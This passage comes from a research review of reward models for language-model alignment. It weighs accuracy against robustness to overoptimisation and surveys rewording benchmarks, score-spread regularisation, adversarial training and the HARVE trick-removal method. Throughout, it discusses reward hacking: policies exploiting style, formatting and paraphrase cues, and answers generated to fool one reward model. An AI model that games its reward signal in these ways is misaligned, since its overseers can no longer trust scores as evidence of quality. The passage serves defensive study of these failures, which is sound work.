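The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful. The experiment used only six reward models, one of which was designed to be perfectly accurate but to train policies slowly. It measured speed early in training, and such a model can still have excellent tolerance. With longer training, gold reward under the imperfect models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with the more accurate models also tended to reach a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

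Measured accuracy depended heavily on which answers were used for testing. The reward model trained only on other models' answers was 76% accurate on such answers but 59% on the policy's own. Reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. In a second experiment, with four public reward models and several policies, the best reward model varied from policy to policy. The one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, produced the largest rise in proxy reward but not the largest in gold reward.

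### Rewording, style and the spread of scores

Some benchmark accuracy comes from features unrelated to answer quality. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 changes to RewardBench that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks. All ten leading reward models it tested lost accuracy, and some fell below chance. In RewardBench's maths pairs, the correct solution's result is always in a box and the incorrect one's is always under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from over 95% to 73% in one case.

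They then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, using the loss

(score − human rating)² + α × (score − score of the paraphrase)²

with α = 10. This has the same form as TRADES, with an ordinary paraphrase in place of the worst attack. Accuracy changed as follows, in per cent:

| Type of pair | Original wording, standard → new | Altered wording, standard → new |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 |
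| Difficult chat | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 |

This is the clearest sign in any of these studies of a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. Outside safety, the new model lost between two and four points on the original pairs and gained between three and four on the altered ones. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from superficial cues, in which case losing it did no harm. On safety, the new model did worse on both the original and the altered pairs, perhaps because its training data contained no explicit safety examples.

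When both reward models selected the best of 64 answers, either for direct use or for further training, another language model preferred the new model's results in up to 59% of comparisons. This gain is useful, but it was measured at only one level of optimisation, so it doesn't show where gold reward would peak.

Counting reversed preferences can miss damage to a reward model. If the model's confidence in the better answer drops from 95% to 60% after a few typos, its accuracy is unchanged. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the confidence on each pair before and after ten realistic kinds of alteration, and tests whether the average drop is larger than chance would produce. The paper reports that the weaknesses found this way affect the performance of policies trained on the reward models.

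Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace the problem to the spread of scores. A reward model's score is the product of its last layer's weights and the network's internal features for the answer. The size of the weights hardly changes in training, so the model widens the gap between good and bad answers mainly by making some feature vectors much longer than others. The lengths then vary unpredictably on unfamiliar text. Their remedy, *batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation*, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

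Bradley-Terry loss + λ × (average score in the training batch)²

Hong and colleagues state that the penalty pushes each score towards zero in proportion to its own size. Differentiating their formula shows instead that every answer in the batch gets the same push, proportional to the batch average. A pair with scores of +100 and −100 incurs no penalty. The penalty fixes the zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not set. Over many random batches, it also mildly discourages differences in overall score between pairs. It doesn't directly shrink the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't necessarily reduce the reward variance that makes training fast.

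Whatever the mechanism, the measured spread did fall. In reinforcement learning, gold reward kept rising with the new reward model but levelled off halfway through with the ordinary one. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of the answers, the effect of the strongest penalty was:

| Pairs | Ordinary loss | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: the worse answer has the more polished style | 47.8% | 55.7% |
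| Normal: both have the same style | 74.0% | 72.5% |
| Easy: the better answer has the more polished style | 88.4% | 81.9% |
| Overall | 70.1% | 70.0% |

The overall score does not show a large change in the new model, which depends less on style. This helps when style is misleading and hurts when style favours the better answer. Because a policy can add polish to any answer, results on the hard pairs better indicate what optimisation will exploit. The benefit may not be general, however. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, tested a similar penalty and left it out of the final design.

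### Training on successful attacks

Adversarial training searches for a reward model's errors and adds them to its training data. Bukharin and colleagues (2025) train a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. They pair each successful attack with an ordinary answer of above-average score, label the ordinary answer as better, and retrain the reward model with about 1,000 such pairs added. After two rounds of this process, the attack no longer works.

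This search finds errors that ordinary optimisation mostly misses. In a test with a synthetic gold reward, the search met the strict criterion for a successful attack on all 128 test prompts. A policy trained for three times the optimal time met the criterion on only 1.3% of them.

When reward models were trained on the attacks, reinforcement learning kept improving the policy for two to three times as many steps. RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, which could be chance. Peak gold reward was only slightly higher, so nearly all the benefit was in tolerance. This is the best evidence that a developer can raise tolerance without losing accuracy.

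The method tripled computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the final policy worse, probably because the attacks resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them. The method also can't find an answer that fools both reward models.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports similar benefits. Policies trained with its adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to their starting point, and a judge model tended to prefer their answers. The smaller drift is weak evidence by itself, because a reward model with low reward variance would also produce it. Strengthening the adversarial training from medium to high did not significantly change the judge's preferences.

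It may also be possible to remove a weakness without retraining. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each matching a good answer with one that uses a known trick. The benchmark covers 13 kinds of trick, and eight reward models were tested on it, with severe failures on some kinds. *HARVE* then uses a few such pairs to find the directions in the network's internal features that correspond to the tricks, and subtracts those directions from the last layer's weights, so that movement along them no longer changes the score. This improved resistance to the tricks more than fine-tuning did and preserved the models' general ability. The method in effect discards weak features of the kind in the image example, apparently with little loss of accuracy. A trick that moves the features in some other direction would still work.

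### When accuracy and tolerance rise together

Gao and colleagues found that more data and larger reward models raised the peak in gold reward and lowered the loss on held-out comparisons. They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal held-out loss are equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data.

That rule fails for small differences. Among the five reward models that Coste and colleagues trained with different seeds, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. The losses were close together, so this result is consistent with a strong relationship between loss and overoptimisation over a wider range. Much of the apparent disagreement about benchmarks may have the same explanation, since leading reward models have such similar accuracy that other properties determine which of them fails first.

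The evidence therefore doesn't support a general tradeoff between accuracy and tolerance. Both rise when a reward model gets better at judging content. The rewording results suggest that a tradeoff can appear when developers hold the data and model size fixed and make the model ignore cues that predict ordinary preferences. Adversarial training seems to avoid this tradeoff, perhaps because it adds information about answers missing from the original data.

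A direct test would be to train a series of reward models on the same data with increasing values of α in the paraphrase loss, then measure each model's accuracy, peak budget and break-even budget. None of these studies runs such a test. Until someone does, developers can reasonably use accuracy on the policy's own answers to discard weak reward models, but they should choose among the rest by optimising against each one.
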